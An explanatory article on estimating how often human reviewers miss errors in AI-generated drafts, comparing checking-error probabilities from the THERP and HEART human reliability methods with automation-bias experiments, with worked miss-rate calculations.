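# How often reviewers miss errors by automated aids and AI, compared with the checking-error probabilities in THERP and HEART

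## Human review as a safeguard with a failure probability

Organisations that use AI systems to prepare work often have a person approve the result before it takes effect. In some hospitals, for example, a language model drafts replies to patients' messages, and a clinician sends the draft, edits it or writes a new answer. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks, includes an exchange with a patient recovering from norovirus who had to send in a stool sample. The model's draft gave the wait as three weeks after the symptoms, and the clinician's own reply advised four.

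Suppose three weeks really was too short for that test, and the clinician had sent the draft unchanged. A wrong output would then have passed a human check and reached the patient. A risk analyst who wants to count the clinician as a safeguard needs to know how often this happens. The analyst can look for a figure in THERP or HEART, two methods from the 1980s that are still used in many industries. Psychologists have also measured how often people follow wrong automated advice, and their figures can be much higher.

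### Human error as a probability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that estimates how often people fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. It developed within probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers work out how a plant can fail and how likely each failure is. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) traces its evolution from the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment of nuclear power plants in the early 1970s. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), prepared for staff of the US nuclear regulator, gives the basic premise that an analyst can treat an operator as a component of the system or as one of the ways a component fails.

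The central quantity is the human error probability, or HEP:

HEP = number of errors of a given kind ÷ number of opportunities to make that error

Someone who copies 1,000 readings and gets three of them wrong has an HEP of 0.003 for that task. "Error" here means any action outside the limits the system can tolerate, and it doesn't imply blame. A clinician who approves a wrong draft has made an error in this sense, whether the cause was haste, a badly designed screen or a mistake in the draft that anyone would have missed.

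Analysts seldom have such counts for the task they are assessing, so they start from a nominal HEP, the handbook value for a type of task before any adjustment for local conditions. They then raise or lower it for circumstances such as stress or inexperience. Boring and Gertman put the HEP between 0.001 and 0.01 for average performance, between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for exceptionally good performance, and between 0.1 and 1 for poor performance.

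A nominal HEP usually comes with an error factor. The analyst multiplies the HEP by this factor to get an upper uncertainty bound and divides by it to get a lower one. For an HEP of 0.001 and an error factor of 5, the bounds are 0.005 and 0.0002. Analysts usually treat the nominal value as the median of a lognormal distribution (one that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale) and the bounds as its 5th and 95th percentiles, so about one case in ten should fall outside them.

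The bounds do not account for an analyst choosing the wrong task. Boring and Gertman illustrate this with a concert pianist. THERP gives an error probability of between 0.003 and 0.01 for routine, repetitive operations. At that rate, a pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance of a Mozart concerto movement with 3,996 critical keystrokes, and no professional could keep a career with that many errors. The figure may be sound for the operations it describes but not for piano playing. The same doubt applies when an analyst takes a checking-error probability from a 1980s control room and uses it for the review of AI drafts.

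### THERP and HEART

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories developed THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, and wrote it up for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The final version appeared in 1983 as the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, matches each step to the nearest entry in the handbook's tables of nominal human error probabilities (HEPs), adjusts the values, and combines them into a probability for the whole job. The tables draw on reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing, as well as expert estimates. Analysts have since applied the method offshore and in medicine, according to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a report for Britain's safety regulator.

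In the 1980 draft, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released for public comment, Swain and Guttmann explained that most of the HEPs were "derived data", meaning extrapolations from related tasks, some only marginally related, or their own best judgement. They called this regrettable and hoped that a large bank of real performance data would follow. They also listed the use of computer systems among the tasks they had not studied.

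Jerry Williams, then at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, first described HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in a 1985 conference paper. It is quicker than THERP because the analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine generic task types, each with its own nominal HEP, instead of matching every small step to a table. The analyst then increases that HEP for whichever of 38 error-producing conditions apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, such as about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task and about 11 for time pressure. The method was never specific to nuclear power, and analysts have used it in healthcare, rail, aviation, the process industries and offshore engineering. Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed about 25,000 papers for *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* and found 180 with usable error data. They revised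 six of the 38 conditions, left the rest unchanged, and added two, one of them for distraction.

Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested both methods by giving thirty practitioners thirty tasks whose true error probabilities only the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. Bell and Holroyd report that the estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods and that no method outperformed the others, though the practitioners could have applied each one more consistently. This is decent evidence that the methods can distinguish error-prone tasks from reliable ones. It is much weaker evidence for any single entry, because a method can rank thirty tasks roughly correctly and still give a probability several times too low for one of them.

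### Automation bias, and two words with two meanings

The experimental evidence centres on automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, reproduces their definition.

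In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Mosier, Skitka describes two kinds of error that the bias leads to. In a commission error, a person acts on an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. Much of the early research took place in aviation, but participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also made both kinds of error when prescribing software gave false alerts or failed to give necessary ones.

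Human reliability analysts and automation-bias researchers define errors of omission and commission differently. Swain and Guttmann define an error of omission as leaving out a task or a required step, and an error of commission as doing the step wrongly. They also count unnecessary actions, actions out of order and actions at the wrong time as errors of commission. Their labels describe what the person did, while the automation-bias labels depend on whether the aid gave bad advice or no warning.

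In the clinic example, the same failure can be classed as an error of omission or of commission. Suppose the clinician must compare every draft with the patient's record before sending it. The draft gives a wait of three weeks, the record shows a test that needs four, and the clinician sends the draft without checking the record. A human reliability analyst modelling the check would record an error of omission because the clinician skipped a required step, while a psychologist studying automation bias would record a commission error because the clinician acted on wrong advice.

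An analyst who models a skipped check as an omission can get the calculation wrong by using "omission error" rates from the psychology literature. Those rates measure how often people miss a problem when their aid fails to warn them, not how often reviewers miss errors in a draft they are given.

### The miss rate

The miss rate avoids the difficulty because it includes every miss, regardless of how the reviewer failed. It is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts or fails to notice. It is also an HEP in the strict sense, because the error is letting a wrong output through and every wrong output is one opportunity to make that error. An analyst can therefore compare a miss rate from an experiment with a checker's failure probability from a handbook, since they are the same kind of quantity.

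Three other figures are easier to collect, and people sometimes use them in place of the reviewer's failure probability. The AI's error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, and it doesn't involve the reviewer. The reviewer's overall accuracy is the share of all outputs, right and wrong, that the reviewer judges correctly. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts.

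Suppose a model produces 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer reads them with some care, catches 35 of the wrong drafts and rejects 20 sound ones. Another approves every draft without reading it.

| | Reviewer who reads the drafts | Reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 965 of 1,000 (96.5%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
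| Approval rate | 945 of 1,000 (94.5%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Miss rate | 15 of 50 (30%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

The two reviewers' overall accuracy differs by 1.5 percentage points, although the second provides no protection. The better the model, the more accuracy overstates the reviewer's performance. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 99 percent.

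Approval rates mislead in a different way, because reviewers reject drafts for many reasons besides error. The clinicians in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* started from the model's draft in 58 percent of their replies, and kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a large New York City health system used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. A clinician may drop a sound draft because it is too long or too stiff, and may keep a wrong one because it reads well, so the lower figure is not necessarily a sign of stricter review. Neither percentage measures the miss rate, which requires a count of the wrong drafts and of how many of them were sent.

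### From miss rate to risk

With the miss rate in hand, the analyst's calculation is a single multiplication:

probability that an error gets through = probability that the output is wrong × miss rate

For the reviewer who reads the drafts, that is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 15 wrong replies in every 1,000 drafts. Multiplying the two probabilities is standard practice in THERP. Boring and Gertman illustrate it with an operator who may fail to restore a valve to its proper position and a checker who may fail to notice. The product is the probability that the valve stays in the wrong position. Both numbers in that example are human error probabilities, but when an AI does the first job, only the checker's number can come from human reliability analysis, and the analyst has to measure the model's error rate separately.

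That measurement is also difficult because someone must decide what counts as wrong, and a reply can be unsuitable for a patient even if every sentence in it is accurate. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that AI drafts often missed clinical context.

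Multiplying the model's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate gives the exact rate of uncaught errors only if both rates are measured on the same errors. A reviewer who catches nearly every misspelt drug name may catch few waiting times that are plausible but wrong. If the model mostly makes errors of the waiting-time kind, a miss rate measured on misspelt drug names will make the review look far more effective than it is.

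The choice of source for the miss rate can easily matter more than everything else in the calculation. THERP gives a value of 0.1 for a routine check against written materials. In one of Skitka's experiments, students running a simulated flight followed an aid's wrong instruction in an average of 3.92 of 6 cases, about 65 percent, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. If a model is wrong in 5 percent of drafts, reviewers would miss 5 errors per 1,000 drafts at the THERP rate and about 33 at the experimental rate. Flying a simulator with a joystick differs from a clinician's work at a desk, and a single experiment cannot overturn a handbook. But the rates differ by a factor of more than six, which is too large to ignore. Before giving the reviewer any credit, the analyst needs to settle whether the handbook values make human review look more effective than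 experiments show it to be.

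## Looking up a checker's failure probability in THERP

Chapter 20 of the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* contains THERP's tables of error probabilities. An analyst who wants a reviewer's miss rate would start with Table 20-22, which covers people who check other people's work. Each entry describes a checking operation and gives its nominal human error probability (HEP). Six entries could apply to a reviewer reading AI output. They appear below beside their earlier versions in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draft of 1980.

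| Checking operation | HEP in 1983 | Bounds with an error factor of 5 | HEP and range in the 1980 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.5) |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.9) |
| One-off check with something to alert the checker | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| Check with active participation, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 | 0.01 (0.005 to 0.5) |
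| Second checker, or the reader in a two-person team | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 (no range) |
| Check of equipment on which the checker's own safety depends | 0.001 | 0.0002 to 0.005 | no entry |

For a routine check with written materials, the upper bound is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02. A reviewer in this category might therefore miss anywhere from one error in 50 to one in two. For a second checker, the upper bound would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the analyst has to cap it at 1, the highest possible probability. A lognormal distribution with a median of 0.5 and an error factor of 5 has nearly a quarter of its area above 1, so the error factor suits small probabilities much better than large ones.

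The long upper tail also raises the expected number of uncaught errors. With an error factor of 5, the mean of the distribution is about 1.6 times its median, so a nominal HEP of 0.1 corresponds to a mean of about 0.16. If a model gets 50 drafts in 1,000 wrong, the analyst should expect a reviewer with this HEP to miss about eight of them, rather than the five obtained by multiplying by the nominal value.

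*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion guide to the handbook, explains that the uncertainty bounds rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. The bounds can therefore vary, as the draft shows. Its lower bound for the first entry is 0.05, whereas the error factor of 5 gives 0.02. Its upper bound for active checking, 0.5, is fifty times the HEP and is probably a misprint for 0.05.

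### How Swain and Guttmann set the values

Most of the entries derive from the 10 percent error probability that the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s assigned to a person monitoring or checking someone else's activities. In the NRC draft, Swain and Guttmann reported that they had found no data to justify changing it as a general approximation. They kept it for the usual kind of check in a nuclear plant, in which the checker has a checklist or written procedure. These checks include looking over a colleague's shoulder and checking written lists.

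THERP doubles the figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for checks without written materials, because oversights are especially likely when the checker has nothing to refer to. It halves the figure to 0.05 for unusual checks, such as when a colleague asks the checker to come and look at something, because a break in routine should make the checker more alert. Both values are adjustments of 0.1 by judgement and provide no independent evidence about checkers.

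A failure probability of 0.01 applies when the checker does part of the work, such as taking a reading with an instrument. Swain and Guttmann judged that this checker is almost as reliable as the original operator.

The value of 0.5 reflects high dependence, THERP's term for a strong link between one person's failure and the next person's. A second checker doesn't expect to find anything wrong after the first has finished, and may see the job as make-work. The same value applies to a two-person team in which one person reads the instructions aloud and checks while the other carries them out, because the reader's part is passive. Swain and Guttmann allowed no credit for a third checker on routine tasks, and advised giving little or no credit to people who check their own work.

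Bell and Swain use the same figure in a worked example. During a reactor accident, one operator works at the control panels while a second is mostly occupied with directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant by telephone. The second operator mostly relies on the first to do the job correctly, but Bell and Swain judge that he will still catch about half of the first operator's errors.

The lowest value, 0.001, has no counterpart in the draft's table of checkers. Someone would check this carefully if their own safety depended on it, as when an electrician makes sure a cable is dead before touching it.

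### Choosing an entry for a person who reads AI output

A clinician who relies on professional knowledge to spot mistakes in a model's draft reply is making a routine check without written materials, for which the nearest value is 0.2. The value for a check with written materials, 0.1, fits better when the hospital supplies a list of things to verify, such as doses and waiting times, and the clinician works through it for every draft. An analyst could argue that a patient record open on the same screen also counts as written material, but this case is weaker. A checklist or procedure directs the checker to particular items, while a record helps only if the clinician already thinks to look.

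The lower value, 0.05, depends on a break in routine, so it is more plausible for a single draft that software has flagged as doubtful than for someone who approves forty drafts a day. Everybody knows AI makes mistakes, and this ought to keep reviewers alert, but it is a weak argument for using 0.05 when the checking is routine.

The draft handbook also allows 0.05 when the checker is known to take extra care over a novice's work, and one could think of the AI as the novice. But Swain and Guttmann warned that nobody can predict this effect in the abstract, and they also described the opposite effect. A checker who believes an operator is reliable expects the work to be correct and will often miss an error in plain view. Reviewers have good reason to believe that a model is reliable if it is right 95 percent of the time.

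Active participation, at 0.01, would mean repeating some of the AI's work. A pharmacist might recalculate a dose, or a lawyer might open each case that a memo cites and read the relevant passage. The low value then applies only to the doses or citations that the reviewer has reworked, and not to the rest of the document, which the same person may have skimmed.

In another arrangement, now common with AI agents, a person watches the agent carry out a series of actions and can interrupt it. The watcher resembles the reader in THERP's two-person team, who passively follows the work as it happens. This suggests a failure probability of 0.5. The match is imperfect because THERP's reader holds the written instructions and dictates each step, whereas the person watching an agent often has to work out what it is trying to do, which makes the watcher's job harder.

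The 0.5 also applies to a second human reviewer. If the first reads without a checklist and misses 0.2 of the errors, the pair miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Adding a third reader would leave the figure at 0.1.

The entry for equipment that affects the checker's own safety will rarely apply. For example, a clinician who sends wrong advice may face a complaint, but the advice endangers the patient's safety, not the clinician's.

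For an ordinary read-through, 0.2 is the most defensible choice, and 0.1 is reasonable where reviewers have a suitable checklist and use it. Among 50 wrong drafts, a reviewer would miss an average of 0.5 at a failure probability of 0.01, 10 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.5. Two analysts using the same table could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 50, even before applying an error factor.

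Even the right entry rests on an assumption that is often untrue of AI output. In the NRC draft, Swain and Guttmann state that the condition to be checked is always directly observable and that "no interpretation is required". For example, a checker who looks at the right valve can see whether it is open or shut. The clinician checking the draft reply to the norovirus patient could see that it gave a wait of three weeks, but nothing on the screen showed whether that was long enough. The clinician had to know the answer or look it up.

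Bell and Swain describe the same limit in the 1983 tables, where most of the HEPs concern rule-based actions, in which a person follows a procedure or standard practice, and there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. Table 20-22 therefore suits a reviewer looking for a missing signature or a name that differs from the one on the form, but it does not cover plausible false statements. An analyst without a better figure may still use 0.2 for such errors, but should treat it as optimistic.

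### Checks that people skip or perform badly

The checking table applies only to checks that people carry out. The draft has a separate table for failures of administrative control, which is how a plant makes sure that staff follow its rules. Swain and Guttmann put the probability of failing to start a checking function at 0.001, of failing to carry out a plant policy when nobody checks at 0.01, and of failing to use available written maintenance procedures at 0.3.

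Checklists had the worst figure. The draft gives a probability of 0.5, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, that a person fails to use one properly, which means performing each step and ticking it off before going on to the next. Some people who reviewed the table thought even 0.5 was too optimistic. At several plants, Swain and Guttmann had watched staff perform several steps and then tick them all off together. Such misuse affects the choice between 0.1, the miss rate with a properly used checklist, and 0.2, the rate without one. If half of all reviews involve a properly used checklist and the other half are no better than reviews without one, the average miss rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

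Skipped reviews raise the figure faster. Let *s* be the share of outputs that a reviewer approves unread and *m* the miss rate when the reviewer does read them. If the reviewer is no more likely to skip a wrong output than a right one, then:

overall miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

If a reviewer skips one output in ten and misses errors in the rest with probability *m* = 0.1, the overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, almost as high as for a reviewer who checks every output without a checklist.

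Swain and Guttmann illustrated the problem with a case from an assembly plant that prided itself on quality. At certain points, a worker had to call an inspector to watch him tighten a part with a torque wrench. The inspector was supposed to find the required torque in his own procedures and watch the meter on the wrench. But when the worker called out, "Hey, Joe, I need an over-the-shoulder," Joe asked him what the torque should be, and the worker told him. The worker then tightened the part while looking back at Joe instead of at the meter, until Joe said it was fine.

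This check would have caught 90 percent of wrong settings if done properly, but it caught none as performed, so an analyst who gave it the normal credit would have understated the probability of failure by a factor of ten. A reviewer who asks a model whether its own draft is correct makes Joe's mistake of taking the standard for the check from the source being checked. An appendix to the NRC draft has a rule against a similar shortcut. A second person who verifies that valves are back in position should go and look at them, not just check the log entries and tags.

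An analyst who uses the checklist figure or the other figures for administrative control should cite the 1980 draft as the source. The handbook went through several rounds of review before 1983, so the final text may give different values.

More recent experience in the nuclear industry supports the concern about superficial checks. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe their consultancy's work for a British nuclear operator, whose records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking activities. Two-person checks there had become habitual, with little real appraisal of the other person's work. Some staff relied on others to spot errors, and some hesitated to challenge someone senior. Watson and Sides also looked for research on how well the standard nuclear checking techniques achieve the reliability organisations need, and found none.

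Their paper gives no error probabilities, so it can't correct the values in Table 20-22, but it helps an analyst choose the right entry for a review. It describes two pairs of operators who have to confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. In the first pair, each operator does the whole check separately, at a different time, while in the second, one operator does the check and the other watches. Both pairs would produce two signatures, so an analyst who saw only the paperwork could easily give them equal credit. The analyst would have to watch the work to discover the difference.

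For the tasks in their handbook, Swain and Guttmann rejected the more radical view that a check can do harm because the person doing the work relaxes. If a checker misses one error in ten, the operator would have to make ten times as many errors before the check lost all its value, and they knew of no such case. The margin shrinks as the miss rate rises. With a miss rate of 0.5, an organisation would lose the whole benefit of review if it switched to a model that made twice as many errors. It might do so because the model was cheaper and a person would be reading the output anyway.

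### The evidence behind the numbers

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, and drew on their own experience of weapons production. The inspectors in those studies had miss rates between 0.1 and 0.7. The handbook's value for a routine check with written materials is 0.1, the lowest rate in that range.

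Swain and Guttmann justified this choice by arguing that checking in a nuclear plant is less passive than typical assembly-line inspection, and that the checker usually knows exactly what to look for. Inspectors did best when defects were fairly common and when they took an active part in the production process and looked for only one or a few well-defined defects. They did worst when 1 percent of items or fewer were defective, inspection was passive, and each item could have several kinds of defect.

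The argument is sensible for valves and switches, but for AI output it suggests that the handbook value is too low. Reading is mostly passive, and a good model makes few errors, which can be of many kinds, from a wrong date to a missing warning. The evidence Swain and Guttmann used puts a reviewer's probability of missing an error in these conditions nearer to 0.7 than to 0.1. That evidence comes from factory inspection, which is very different from reading a letter, so it gives reason to doubt the handbook value but doesn't provide a replacement.

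In one of the factory experiments, experienced inspectors from an electronics assembly plant found 45 percent of the defects in a first inspection and about 15 percent more in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection they found essentially nothing new. If the percentages refer to all the defects, the second inspection missed 40 of the remaining 55 percent, a miss rate of about 0.73. THERP's value for a second checker is lower, at 0.5, even though Swain and Guttmann expected second checkers in a real plant to be less motivated than these inspectors, who knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

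The final edition still used these extrapolations instead of measurements. In *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, Swain (1978) had already called the handbook's figures derived data and described the project as expanding the error analyses in the Reactor Safety Study. Six years later Minogue, the NRC's research director, sent the finished handbook to colleagues who regulated reactors. In his covering letter, *Research Information Letter No. 140*, he told them that the HEPs were still primarily derived data, some of it from the space programme and oil refining. He recommended caution so that users would not make unwarranted assumptions about how precise the estimates were.

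By then, according to Minogue, 29 specialists had used the draft handbook to solve nuclear plant problems in an exercise, 13 European experts had formally reviewed it, and about 60 more people had reviewed it informally. Such reviews can expose unclear instructions and implausible values, but finding out how often a checker misses an error requires counting the misses.

The values also assume narrower conditions than those in most offices and hospitals. Bell and Swain list the handbook's default assumptions: the plant is running normally, the staff are under no unusual stress, they are licensed or otherwise qualified, they have at least six months in their present jobs, and administrative control is about average for the industry. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, the handbook doubles the HEP of a step-by-step task. On that basis, a hurried reviewer's HEP would rise from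 0.2 to 0.4.

THERP is still used despite its age. The 2016 training course by Boring and Gertman reprints the tables of Chapter 20 in an appendix. Julius (2022), in *Is THERP Still Relevant after 60 Years?*, argues that long experience shows the method works well for operating nuclear plants. He also says that its HEPs rest on empirical data. For checkers this is only loosely true, because the data came from other workers doing other jobs.

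Julius acknowledges that parts of THERP are outdated and that it lacks a cognitive model, meaning an account of how people interpret a situation and decide what to do. He also lists automation, digital controls and computer-based procedures among the areas where THERP's suitability still needs to be assessed.

In such a case, an analyst can use numbers from outside THERP. Bell and Swain tell analysts to replace the handbook's data if they can find better data on human performance.

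## Deriving a checker's failure probability in HEART

HEART has no generic task type for finding errors in completed work, because all of its task types describe doing the work itself. To estimate a reviewer's miss rate, an analyst has to pick a task type that resembles reviewing and use its nominal HEP as a proxy.

*Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) lists the nine types with their nominal values and their 5th and 95th percentile bounds. In a chapter of *Advances in Human Error, Reliability, Resilience, and Performance* (Boring, 2017), Bell and Williams compared eight of these types with published experiments. The table shows both sets of values and how many of 50 wrong drafts a reviewer would miss at each nominal HEP.

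| Generic task type | Nominal HEP (bounds) | Misses among 50 wrong drafts | HEP from later experiments (bounds) | Sources for the later HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.97) | 27.5 | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.85) | 7 |
| Changing or restoring a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.42) | 13 | 0.17 (0.02 to 1) | 15 |
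| Complex task needing high comprehension and skill | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.28) | 8 | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.6) | 37 |
| Fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) | 4.5 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.19) | 54 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | 0.02 (0.007 to 0.045) | 1 | 0.02 (0.005 to 0.09) | 46 |
| Changing or restoring a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 (0.0008 to 0.007) | 0.15 | 0.001 (0.00002 to 0.04) | 6 |
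| Very familiar, well-designed task done to the highest standards by an expert with time to correct errors | 0.0004 (0.00008 to 0.009) | 0.02 | 0.002 (0.0002 to 0.01) | 8 |
| Correct response to a system command, with an automated supervisory system that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 (0.000006 to 0.0009) | 0.001 | 0.00004 (no bounds) | 2 |
| Miscellaneous task that fits no other description | 0.03 (0.008 to 0.11) | 1.5 | none | none |

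The nominal HEP for the complex task is 8,000 times that for the response to a system command. An analyst could estimate that the same reviewer would miss 8 in 50 wrong drafts or 1 in 50,000, depending on which task description the analyst thinks is closest.

### Choosing a proxy

Judging the waiting time in the norovirus draft is most like the complex task, at 0.16. Checking that the name on a letter matches the name on the record is much simpler, and people tend to do it quickly, so 0.09 suits it better. For someone who compares names all day, it might count as the routine task, at 0.02.

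A reviewer who pays scant attention can get a lower HEP than one who works carefully, because the value of 0.09 applies only to fairly simple tasks. An analyst might choose 0.09 for medical advice because the reviewers are in a hurry. That would ignore the condition that the task be fairly simple, and it would cut the estimated miss rate by almost half.

The task type with a value of 0.003 is a poor match for a reviewer, although its description includes the phrase "with some checking". It describes a person who operates a system by following a procedure and does some checking as part of that job. A reviewer with this HEP would miss one wrong output in 333, a rate over thirty times lower than THERP's for a routine check with written materials.

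The value of 0.0004 applies only if the person is highly motivated, highly trained and fully aware of the consequences of failure. Few organisations could say this of everyone who approves AI drafts.

The lowest value is the riskiest to use when assessing AI review, because its description mentions an automated system that helps the person. That system has to interpret the situation accurately, but a miss rate covers only cases in which the AI's output is wrong, so the AI under review can't meet the condition. The value might apply if a separate, accurate system flagged the error and the reviewer only had to respond to the flag.

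An analyst who decides that none of the other task types fits can use the miscellaneous type, which has a failure probability of 0.03. That is about a fifth of the value for a complex task. It would be strange to assume that a reviewer misses so many fewer errors because the task was hard to classify.

NARA, a nuclear version of HEART that Kirwan and colleagues published in 2005, comes closer to having an entry for checkers. Chandler and colleagues list its task types, which include a routine check of plant status, with a failure probability of 0.03. This is a check on equipment, such as whether a pump is running, so it suits a reviewer who confirms that a form is complete. Identifying a situation from a complex pattern of alarms and indications, at 0.2, is a better analogy for judging whether advice is correct. That value is close to HEART's for a complex task and equals THERP's for a routine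 check without written materials. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although only the THERP value was meant for a checker.

For most AI output that needs professional judgement, 0.16 is therefore the most defensible HEART value, though other analysts may disagree. Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low because different people may choose different types for the same task, and they note that a small change in the task's description can lead to a different type.

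They also quote Williams's 1988 summary of two validation exercises, one of which he ran himself. About 70 percent of HEART assessments were within a factor of 10 of the measured value, and more than 85 percent were within a factor of 100. The estimates tended to be slightly too high, which is safer than too low. This may be precise enough to find the weakest step in a chemical plant, but it is poor for judging a reviewer. If the estimate is 0.1, a factor of 10 either way ranges from a reviewer who misses one error in a hundred to one who misses them all.

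### How well the experiments support the task values

To compare HEART with later experiments, Bell and Williams each independently matched the tasks to HEART's task types, and agreed in most cases. They took only one data point from each experiment so that no single study would dominate. HEART's nominal values correlated with the new averages at 0.98.

As with Kirwan's test of the two methods, a high correlation is weak evidence that any single value is accurate, especially when the nominal HEPs range from 0.55 to 0.00002. The experiments gave a value five times higher than the original method's for the very familiar task and three times lower for following procedures.

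The average failure probability for the complex task, which matters most for reviewers, rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, and the new figure is based on 37 studies with about 440,000 trials. The bounds changed much more. A reviewer would miss between 6 and 14 of 50 wrong drafts under the original bounds, and between 2.5 and 30 under the new ones. An analyst who uses 0.16 should use the wider bounds with it.

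The evidence is thinnest for the lowest HEPs, which would give a reviewer the most credit. Only two sources support the value for responding to a system command, and six support the value for following procedures. In Boring's volume, Bell and Williams describe some of the missing data as urgently needed.

### Adjusting the nominal value

The nominal HEPs assume perfect working conditions. The analyst adjusts them for error-producing conditions with this formula:

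HEP = *N* × ∏ [(*Mᵢ* − 1) × *pᵢ* + 1]

*N* is the nominal HEP of the chosen task type, and *Mᵢ* is the maximum multiplier for the *i*th condition that applies. The assessed proportion, *pᵢ*, is the analyst's judgement of how much of that condition's full effect is present, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The symbol ∏ means that the analyst multiplies together the brackets for all the conditions. A bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, so the condition has no effect, and equals the full multiplier when the proportion is 1.

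Bell and Holroyd work through an example for a person who follows a procedure, with a nominal HEP of 0.003:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assessed proportion | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Need to use a technique opposite to the familiar one | 6 | 1 | (6 − 1) × 1 + 1 = 6 |
| Misperception of risk | 4 | 0.8 | (4 − 1) × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 |

The result is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 = 0.11, nearly 37 times the nominal value. If the product exceeds 1, the analyst sets it to 1.

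With a starting value as high as 0.16, the HEP quickly reaches its limit of 1. Suppose two analysts choose the complex task and add a shortage of time, which has a maximum multiplier of 11. One judges the proportion to be 0.2, which multiplies the starting value by 3 and gives an HEP of 0.48. The other judges it to be 0.6, which multiplies the starting value by 7 and takes the HEP past 1. A modest difference of opinion about how rushed the reviewers are therefore changes the prediction from catching about half the errors to catching none.

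Bell and Holroyd list this subjectivity among HEART's drawbacks, along with the risk of counting a condition twice because the task description already includes it. For example, the task type with an HEP of 0.09 covers tasks done rapidly. If an analyst chose it for a hurried reviewer and then applied the full multiplier for shortage of time, the HEP would be 0.09 × 11 = 0.99.

### What HEART implies about the value of a checker

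HEART has no task type for checkers, but one of its conditions is little or no independent checking, which has a maximum multiplier of 3. The multiplier applies to the person who does the work, whose errors become up to three times as likely to go uncorrected when nobody checks the result.

An analyst can work backwards from this to a miss rate. Suppose 30 of a person's errors go uncaught without any checking. With good independent checking, at least 10 would still go uncaught, since the multiplier can't exceed 3. The checker would catch at most 20 of the 30 and miss at least a third. A miss rate of one third corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 3, compared with 10 for THERP's routine check with written materials and 5 for a routine check without them.

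For a check that is only partly adequate, the same reasoning gives:

implied miss rate = (1 + 2*p*) ÷ 3

Here *p* is the assessed proportion for the checking condition, so 0 means good checking and 1 means no checking. At *p* = 0.5, the implied miss rate is two-thirds.

Williams did not present the multiplier as a measure of how well checkers perform, and it may combine several effects. For instance, a person who expects an inspection might work more carefully, so the checker would account for less of the reduction in errors. An AI model does not become more careful when it will be checked unless someone has designed it to. The implied miss rate of one-third is therefore rough, but it is useful because it shows an inconsistency in HEART. An analyst can put a good checker's miss rate at 0.33 using the checking condition, 0.16 using the complex task, or 0.02 using the routine task.

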